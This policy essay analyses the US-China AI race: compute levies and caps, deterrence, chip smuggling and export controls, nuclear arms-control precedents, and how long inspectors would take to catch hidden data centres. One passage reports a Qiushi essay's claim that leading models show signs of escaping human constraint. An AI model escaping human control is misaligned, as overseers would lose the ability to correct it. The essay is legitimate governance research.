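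That condition is doubtful. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible". Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they expected a rival to gain a decisive lead.

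Each state would also have to know how far the other had progressed, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes as harder than the proposal assumes. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage does not stop better algorithms and chips from accumulating. They expect deterrence to slow progress for a while but not to stop it permanently.

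Deterrence could also undermine the instruments it is meant to support. A government that expected attacks on its data centres might build spare ones, which would raise its demand for compute under a levy. Under a cap, it would have another reason to hide chips, since a register of declared sites could also serve as a list of targets. Inspections under a cap would, however, give each state the view of the other's progress that deterrence lacks.

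A threat restrains a rival only if the rival expects to be left alone when it complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and considers how the United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to strike first. One speculative option is to make key assets, such as AI systems or weapons, lock or degrade if credible evidence showed that the United States had struck first. It could evade this by training new systems without the mechanism, though detection of that training could also trigger the lock. If such a promise worked, coming second would be less frightening, which would lower the part of the stakes that the danger of AI does not reduce.

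### If being first matters less

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and his co-author Allan Dafoe doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become military dominance. In a 2023 paper, they drew on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity to argue that the advantage may go to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy, even if another country develops it first. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI at about the human level, but expect a decisive advantage only from a sudden leap beyond that level.

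Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to expect a small prize. Military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons, and factories take time to make them. A country whose AI is one step ahead may have no decisive advantage, even if one that is 15 steps ahead would. Getting that far ahead is difficult because a rival can learn from released models or steal unreleased ones. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to have reached only the second or third of five security levels, and the fifth is meant to keep out the best-resourced states.

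The stake depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. If being ahead is worth $100 billion a year, a ten-year lead is worth $1 trillion, but the stake is only $100 billion if the rival catches up within a year. At that smaller stake, each state would buy 1 million chips for the race without any levy, so a cap of 2 million would constrain neither. Even under a cap of 1 million, a million hidden chips would be worth about $17 billion, less than they cost.

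Countries would still want chips for other purposes, because running AI models in hospitals, factories and offices takes a great deal of compute. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo complains that American policy neglects these benefits in favour of a hypothetical decisive advantage. If Triolo is right, a levy on every chip would mostly discourage useful work. A charge or limit on large training runs would be a better fit, because countries could go on spreading the models they already had.

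Accidents also reduce the value of AI to the country that uses it most. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that disruptive incidents may become a persistent part of life with AI. A country's gains then depend on how much benefit remains after the damage from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. That gives it a selfish reason to be careful, even without a levy or a cap.

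Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race and the 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about the prize, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state that is even slightly unsure of its rival still does better to race, since it gets the same 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Trusting the rival can make holding back the better choice only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. If that payoff were 2, a state would do better to hold back if it thought its rival more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

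The best objection is that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely. The prize would then be largest when the winner was least likely to keep it. This weakens the argument for racing but does not defeat it, because a state may care more about denying the prize to a rival than about keeping it, as the example of second place showed.

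### When only one government changes its mind

Arguing that winning is worth less requires no inspectors, but the argument may persuade only one side. Suppose one state comes to value winning at $500 billion while the other still values it at $1 trillion. In the contest model, the persuaded state ends up in the same position as if it alone paid a 100 percent levy, with a one in three chance of winning. Its new officials and their predecessors might well disagree about whether accepting those odds was wise.

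Marsh points out that waiting for both sides to change their minds would make a deal harder to verify, because China is building up its own chip supply and the world's stock of compute keeps growing. He suggests starting with mutual transparency about AI progress and checks on large data centres, which would not limit either side.

The stake can also rise. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In the same example, if Beijing had valued winning at $500 billion and Washington's warnings convinced it that the true figure was $1 trillion, the two countries' combined chip purchases would rise by half. China would more than double its purchases, and the United States would also buy more to keep up.

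## How much will states pay to stay ahead?

Sceptics about a levy, its supporters and the people who want to lower the stakes first are each guessing what governments do when compute gets more expensive. Their guesses lead to different predictions:

- If a state's demand is nearly fixed, with an elasticity of about 0.1, a levy hardly reduces its purchases. Where private companies cut back, the government buys what they no longer will.
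- If a state behaves like a contestant in the contest model, with an elasticity of 1, doubling the price halves its purchases.
- If the stake is modest, a state buys little compute for the race at any price. It may even let its rival have some in return for things it wants more, such as export earnings.

All the evidence on which prediction is right is indirect.

### What leaders say

In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat". Taken literally, Trump's answer describes a contest in which only the winner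 gains anything, and sceptics expect a government in such a contest to pay almost any price.

Trump's remarks in November were less absolute. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want rules that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Someone who fears a deep second place presumably minds a narrow one less, and a state that thinks this way has some reason to buy fewer chips when they cost more. Ten days later, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Because his statements changed this much within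 two weeks, they are a poor guide to how much he would pay to stay ahead.

Trump complained to CBS about rules that would bind American companies while China had none. That complaint doesn't quite apply to a common levy, which would bind both countries. He came closest to addressing mutual limits before Xi's visit in September, when he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

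Chinese publications close to the leadership have sounded more worried about AI itself. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay says that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraint and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. It also blames unnamed countries for repeated one-sided export controls, which it says have damaged trust between the great powers. As jacquesthibs points out, it does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

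The journal's website, 求是网, later published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair global AI governance system"). The article recommends that governments draw red lines for safety but leave industry room to experiment, and that each country choose its own form of regulation. It also recommends that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and that poorer countries get help with computing power. A limit on frontier compute would be among the most sensitive subjects for two rivals, so if the article reflects official thinking, Beijing would probably want to discuss it last.

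Xi has also talked about catching up. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, quotes him telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Chhabra was arguing that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, so he had a reason to pick those lines.

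Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that stricter chip controls and action against Chinese labs that copy American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic fears that an authoritarian government with the best models could automate repression and deploy new military capabilities within weeks. The company competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrain, and its stake is not the same as Washington's. Even so, it describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. On that view, there is no single programme size below which compute is worthless. This counts against the threshold model, though the stake could still be very large.

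Some of Washington's actions don't fit well with talk of doing whatever it takes to win. 周 (2026) (Zhou Li) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, that the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, although American forces had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou sees this as a conflict within the government over who controls AI. Officials who thought the country's survival depended on its leading labs would probably have settled the dispute differently.

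### Who buys the chips

Most of the money in the race is private. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

Direct public spending looks much smaller. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, mostly for drones and not for frontier models. Anthropic puts Beijing's investment in AI and semiconductors at "tens of billions of dollars", without saying over how many years. The European Union has set up a €20 billion fund for AI computing centres, but by June 2026 nobody had started building one. Governments also give tax breaks, including the $75 billion that Ramzanali counted, though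 not all of that was for AI.

In a contest between equals, each side spends a quarter of its stake. If all $670 billion were a bid for national advantage, the American stake would be about $2.7 trillion. If only the Pentagon's $13.4 billion counted, it would be about $54 billion. Neither figure measures the stake well, because companies buy chips mainly to earn revenue, and a government whose companies are already ahead does not need to pay for a lead. Low public spending is therefore consistent with either a modest stake or a huge one that the government has not yet had to spend much to protect.

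Companies will probably respond to a levy because they seek profit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. In their model, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the centre's value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and a moderate tariff on servers costs $172 million. Delay postpones revenue of nearly $200 million a month and can leave money tied up in an idle building. It also postpones a developer's next model, so they estimate that opening the largest sites months earlier is worth billions of dollars. They call their conclusions tentative because much of the data is private.

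In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put his company's share of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $35 billion, which implies $3.5 billion of equipment for 100 megawatts. A 16 percent levy on that equipment would cost a company roughly as much as a year's delay. Companies would therefore pay a small levy to avoid waiting, so a levy of 10 or 20 percent is unlikely to slow the leaders. A 100 percent levy would cost $3.5 billion, more than a third of the centre's $10 billion value. If that value is what remains after costs, the average American project would still be worth building under a 100 percent levy, but one worth a third as much would not.

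Power is a small part of the total cost, while computing equipment accounts for most of the capital cost, so the electricity figure does not show that a high levy would have little effect on companies.

At least one company has also paused a project that faced high costs. 周 reports that in April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in north-east England that would have used between 8,000 and 31,000 chips. Industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in the United States, and a grid connection would have taken three to eight years. By the Carnegie figures, paying four times as much for power would cost a 100-megawatt site about $1.3 billion, and a three-year delay would probably cost somewhat more. OpenAI could have been responding to either. The pause also doesn't show that OpenAI bought fewer chips overall, since it could put them in another country. A common levy would be harder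 to avoid by moving.

Even if companies cut back sharply, a government could replace what they stopped buying. Suppose their elasticity of demand is 1 and they face a 100 percent levy. They still spend $670 billion a year, but half of it is now tax, so they buy only $335 billion worth of compute. The treasury collects the other $335 billion, exactly enough to buy the compute they gave up at its pre-levy price. Any levy the government paid on that compute would return to the treasury.

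The same is true at any levy rate when the elasticity is 1. A levy of *t* on companies that spend *E* raises *tE*/(1 + *t*), which is also the value of the compute they drop. A determined state could therefore use the revenue to undo the whole slowdown without raising any other tax.

Replacing the lost $335 billion would take about 1 percent of American GDP every year, compared with about 0.4 percent for the Apollo programme at its peak. Washington could afford this if it were frightened enough, but the public would notice, and other departments would want the money. How a country would respond to price therefore depends on what its treasury does with the revenue, and a finding that companies respond to price doesn't settle the question.

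### What happened when chips became scarce

American export controls, which began in their present form in 2022, give some evidence of how buyers respond to higher prices. They limit the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy legally, which raises the price for anyone who still wants them.

Many buyers have got around American restrictions on chip sales. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, a practice American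 law did not then prevent. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand (China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026)).

The black market also shows what buyers would pay. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with Nvidia's restricted B200 chips were selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. A premium that size is surprisingly small if demand is nearly fixed, because buyers who can't do without a chip will bid up its price a great deal when supply falls. With constant elasticity, the price would rise as follows:

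| Elasticity | Price if a tenth of supply disappears | Price if half of supply disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 times as high | 1,024 times as high |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |

A 50 percent premium is consistent with an elasticity of 0.1 only if the controls reduced supply by about 4 percent. Chinese executives describe a much worse shortage. One, at a large cloud company, said that access to the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. If the controls halved supply, the same premium implies an elasticity of about 1.7.

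That figure probably overstates how much a common levy would reduce demand, because Chinese companies had substitutes. They could buy weaker American chips or Chinese ones, or rent restricted chips abroad, and a levy on all compute would make all of these more expensive. Smuggled chips also come without a warranty and with legal risks, so their real cost is higher than their price. But even a premium of several hundred percent would be far below what the sceptics' elasticity implies for a large cut in supply.

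In January 2026 Washington combined a charge with a quantity limit. It would consider licences for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, cap sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States, and take a 25 percent charge. Press reports that month said first that Chinese customs officers were stopping H200s at the border, and later that Beijing had approved some purchases by its largest technology companies. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips where they could. Officials who expected the race to end within two years probably would not have held up chips to help their own chipmakers, so Beijing seems either to have a modest stake in the race or to be thinking about a much longer one.

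The scheme was a poor test of a levy because 25 percent was less than the reported premium on smuggled chips. It lowered the price for a company that had been paying 50 percent extra, and it also limited quantity.

A US decision to sell chips to China does give some indication of how large the United States thinks the stake is. Suppose again that the stake is $1 trillion and that the United States has 9 million chips and China 1 million. In the contest model, each extra chip that China gets costs the United States $90,000 in expected winnings. A 25 percent charge on a $25,000 chip brings in $6,250. Even if the whole price counted as an American gain, a sale would be worthwhile only if the stake were below about $280 billion.

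American officials had other reasons to allow sales. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips are less likely to switch to Huawei's, and an H200 is worth less in a race than the chips American labs use. So the calculation doesn't prove that the American stake is below $280 billion, but the sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that the country would lose everything by coming second.

Washington became stricter in November, after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive had strengthened China hawks in Congress. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips then required American licences for advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Because the scandal helped to bring about this tightening, it is weak evidence that officials had raised their estimate of the stake.

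Moonshot responded the same week by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Earlier in November, it had reportedly been looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

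This is good evidence that less compute slows a developer down, an effect that both a levy and a cap rely on. It is weak evidence about price, because Moonshot lost access to chips and could not regain it by paying more. It also doesn't show what Beijing would pay, since the reports concern a company's plans, not a state decision.

Even the role of the Chinese state is disputed. In The Cairo Review, Triolo writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Anthropic answers such arguments by pointing out that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both could be right, since an army can use a finished model without having paid for the compute that trained it. In that case, a levy would fall first on a company.

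### What states paid for the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments accepted heavy costs for security. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's leader, said in 1965 that if India built the bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass" if they had to, but would get one of their own. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, when it also withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. North Korea kept working towards a bomb through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and first tested one in 2006. United Nations sanctions later banned most of North Korea's exports, which fell by more than 80 percent in 2018, but the country kept its weapons.

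South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure to end their nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea began its secret programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. Washington threatened to hold back finance for a nuclear power station and to reconsider the alliance, and in 1976 Seoul cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Taiwan stopped weapons-related work under American pressure in the late 1970s but later resumed it. In 1988, Washington made Taiwan close the reactor involved after one of its nuclear scientists defected with evidence.

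The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that comparing countries like these four, where sanctions seem to work about half the time, is misleading because it leaves out weapons programmes that were never started. After Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection had good reason not to start one. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with less to lose, so sanctions failed against them. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, Miller concluded that sanctions had deterred new programmes but had not stopped those already under way.

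Miller's finding gives some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Many governments place a limited value on the security at stake, and a high enough cost will change their minds. But the United States and China depend less than any other state on others for protection, and both already have large AI industries. China does depend on American-designed chips, which Chhabra calls its largest single vulnerability, though Beijing has responded by funding its own chip industry. If Washington tried to impose a charge on China alone, China would probably respond more like Pakistan than South Korea.

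A common levy would differ from sanctions because each government would collect it by agreement and charge it on each chip, whereas sanctions punish a country for having a programme at all. Nuclear weapons come close to an all-or-nothing purchase, since a state with one working bomb is in a very different position from a state with none. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of whether a frightened government will stay in a race than of how much it will buy.

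The size of nuclear arsenals hints at how much states will pay for quantity. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Pakistan's arsenal at about 170 warheads and North Korea's at about 50, compared with thousands each for the United States and Russia. Pakistan and North Korea had paid a great deal to become nuclear powers, but neither tried to match the largest arsenals. Cost is only part of the explanation, since a few dozen warheads may be enough to deter an attack. A small capability may not be enough in AI if a state's security depends on keeping up with its rival.

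### Companies, governments and the missing test

The evidence on companies suggests an elasticity above 0.1. If demand hardly responded to price, the black-market premium would be much higher than 50 percent. A 100 percent levy would also take a large share of a data centre's value, which would give companies reason to cut back. An elasticity around 1 seems a reasonable working guess, though it could easily be half that. Frontier labs that value a few months' head start at billions would cut back less than ordinary cloud companies, so a moderate levy might mostly remove the less dangerous projects.

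The evidence suggests that governments currently value staying ahead less than their speeches imply. Washington let China buy advanced chips in return for a 25 percent charge, and Beijing held some of them up at the border. But neither government has yet faced a serious prospect of losing. Pakistan and North Korea show how much a government may sacrifice once it thinks its survival is in question, so an estimate made in a calm year could be badly wrong in a crisis.

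Moonshot could provide an early test of how much Beijing will pay to stay ahead. If the company loses access to overseas chips, Beijing can let its model releases slow or pay for replacement compute. Quick, open-ended help would support the sceptics, especially if it went to several labs and displaced other spending. If releases slowed for a year and no rescue came, that would suggest the state's demand is more flexible than they think. The equivalent test in the United States would be whether Washington paid to finish data centres if investors stopped financing them.

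A small trial levy would be more direct. A 25 percent levy would reduce purchases by 20 percent if the elasticity were 1, but by only about 2 percent if it were 0.1. But when computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a 20 percent reduction amounts to a delay of less than three months, which would be easy to miss in the total. The two governments would need to publish how much compute public money pays for, separately from what companies buy themselves. If companies cut their purchases while publicly funded compute rose by the same amount, the levy would have shifted spending from companies to governments without slowing the race.

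## Would secret cheating be caught in time?

A government can sign a cap without trusting its rival if it expects to find out about cheating while it can still respond. This response window runs from the start of the rival's secret advance to the moment the rival overtakes the government. Inspectors who need ten months to find a hidden data centre are quick enough if the window is a year, but too late if it is six months.

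### Battleships, germs and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty had no inspectors, and some navies cheated on size. Italy's *Littorio*, laid down in 1934, displaced about 40,700 tons, 16 percent over the limit.

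British officials had expected cheating on that scale and could tolerate it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British assessment that "large excess would be readily detected" without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could watch. When Japan wanted more ships than the treaty allowed, it openly gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, which ended the limits two years later.

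The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that passed for civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected cheating but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 17 years after the convention opened for signature.

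The strategic arms treaties first limited what satellites could count. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet. Satellites cannot see the warheads inside a missile, so later treaties that limited warheads needed inspectors. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and the two countries carried out 328 on-site inspections under it. Even that arrangement depended on politics. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine.

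Finding a violation doesn't guarantee a quick response. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. NIPP, a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP 2026). The six-year delay did little harm with one radar, but few people who worry about an AI race think they would have that long.

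A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. The work inside is harder to monitor, as with biological research, because a building that trains a forbidden model looks the same from the outside as one that answers customers' questions.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Inspectors could check for secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is where most arms control fails. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain why states so rarely limit their arms, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, and a rival could use what they learn in a war or an arms race.

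A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it finds. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that limit allows, no level of openness works and the states arm. If openness didn't put the inspected side at a military disadvantage, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could agree to more inspection.

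Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the resulting suspicion contributed to the 2003 war. The office that had hidden the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, Britain similarly refused inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how weak those forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

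Negotiators can sometimes narrow the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the others.

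Coe and Vaynman say their three sets of cases cover almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They chose cases where they could test the theory in detail, so the figure doesn't mean the trade-off explains 40 percent of all failures. A simpler objection is that some states arm because they want superiority and would refuse a limit even if inspections were harmless.

The theory is still discouraging for AI. It predicts the most trouble where a capability is small, quick to deploy or hard to tell from civilian activity, and where inspected sites hold other secrets. Data centres hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), research code and customers' data. A more closed state also has more to lose from openness, which suggests that Beijing would lose more than Washington from the same inspections.

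Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If so, a change of president might matter as much as a better inspection device.

### How long the window stays open

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long a leading country would have to respond to secret cheating. In its scenario, the leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause research that makes AI more capable, while safety research continues. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to reach the paused leader. This is longer than its original lag because 81 percent of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

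The time available to catch a cheater shrinks during the pause even if both sides obey. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so research speed at a given level of capability doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore begins at the same capability but with more chips. It catches up in 8.6 months if it starts after one year of pause and in 5.7 months if it starts after two, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

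A fixed deadline for inspectors therefore becomes less adequate as the pause goes on. If they are expected to find a violation within a year and take ten months, they catch cheating that begins at the start of the pause in time. If the cheating begins a year later, they find it more than a month after the follower has caught up.

Gan then considers whether the two governments would choose to comply. With invented payoffs, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if nobody answers in time. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating is worth

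1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

which equals 2.5 when *p* is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Any higher chance of discovery makes compliance the better choice.

At that threshold, 68 percent of secret attempts would still succeed. The average wait for a discovery would be about 31 months, far longer than the 12-month window. The agreement holds only because each government thinks cheating is no better than obeying, and that depends heavily on the payoffs. If an unanswered advance were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the required chance of discovery would rise to 62.5 percent.

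Gan also assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to the number of discoveries it would produce per month, so a shorter window makes the same 32 percent chance of discovery more expensive. A country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of a 32 percent chance of timely discovery | Most each country would pay |
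|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

At month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months, the cost of monitoring good enough to deter cheating passes 1.5 and exceeds what the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until at least month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause has so little time left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement could start. A two-month delay between finding a violation and restarting would end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

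The two governments could already work on reducing that delay. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported in September that the next exchange in their dialogue was due by November. A direct channel for warnings wouldn't detect hidden chips, but it could save weeks of arguing about whom to contact.

A cautious government would want much better odds than 32 percent. Models of nuclear safeguards use a target of about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). By Gan's formula, monitoring with a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating within 12 months would cost each country 5.2, about three and a half times what it gains from the agreement. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes for that gain to cover the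 nuclear standard, even on the first day.

### What the model assumes

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

Several assumptions make the agreement look more durable than it might be. The baseline assumes that the rivals are far from equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, no agreement with such a follower could begin. If two countries have the same capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the agreement depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation never works if six months is enough, and lasts until month 12.4 if it takes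 12 months.

The leader must also be willing to restart the race when it finds a violation. In the baseline game, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would still rather race than wait. But Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario puts the risk of a race at 80 percent. A leader facing that risk would do better to tolerate the cheating, and a follower that knew this would not fear discovery. Safety research during the pause makes a restart less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Better detection would not help before month 6.1, because the leader would not respond to a violation.

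Other assumptions make the agreement look worse. In the baseline, a country loses its position as soon as the other passes its paused model. But a leader that restarted only after the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear. Gan also assumes the cheat can run its whole normal programme in secret. A cheat that could hide only a tenth of its compute would do its own research at about a third of the speed, which would leave more time to catch it.

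Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that everyone believes their findings. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, and Gan acknowledges that it leaves out the security countries lose by being open to inspection. As a rough extension, suppose that what the inspectors learn reduces each country's security by 0.5, whether or not anyone cheats. The most a country would pay for monitoring would then fall from 1.5 to 1.0, and the agreement would last about six months instead of 19.

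In this model, the window shortens only because compute keeps growing, so a cap on the total stock of chips would stop it from shortening. A levy that slowed growth would also help. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the window after two years would be at least 8.6 months instead of 5.7. In practice, better algorithms would keep shortening the window under either a cap or a levy. Matched safety research extends the baseline date from month 18.9 to 25.5, because a pause that reduces more danger is worth more to both sides.

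### Looking for a hidden data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first, because hidden sites give fewer signs as they get smaller.

Their central figure is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A computer program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level, though four is too few to draw a firm conclusion. The last column below adds how long each site would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with every chip at full speed.

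| Size of the site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building too small for them | About 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | About 3 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 32 years |

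For now, the sites that are hardest to find are too slow to matter much for training a model of that size. This helps a cap, but it may not last. The compute that a given model needs falls by a factor of three each year. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If both trends continue, a job that needs a 10-megawatt site today would need about 2 megawatts next year, in the range where the program missed everything.

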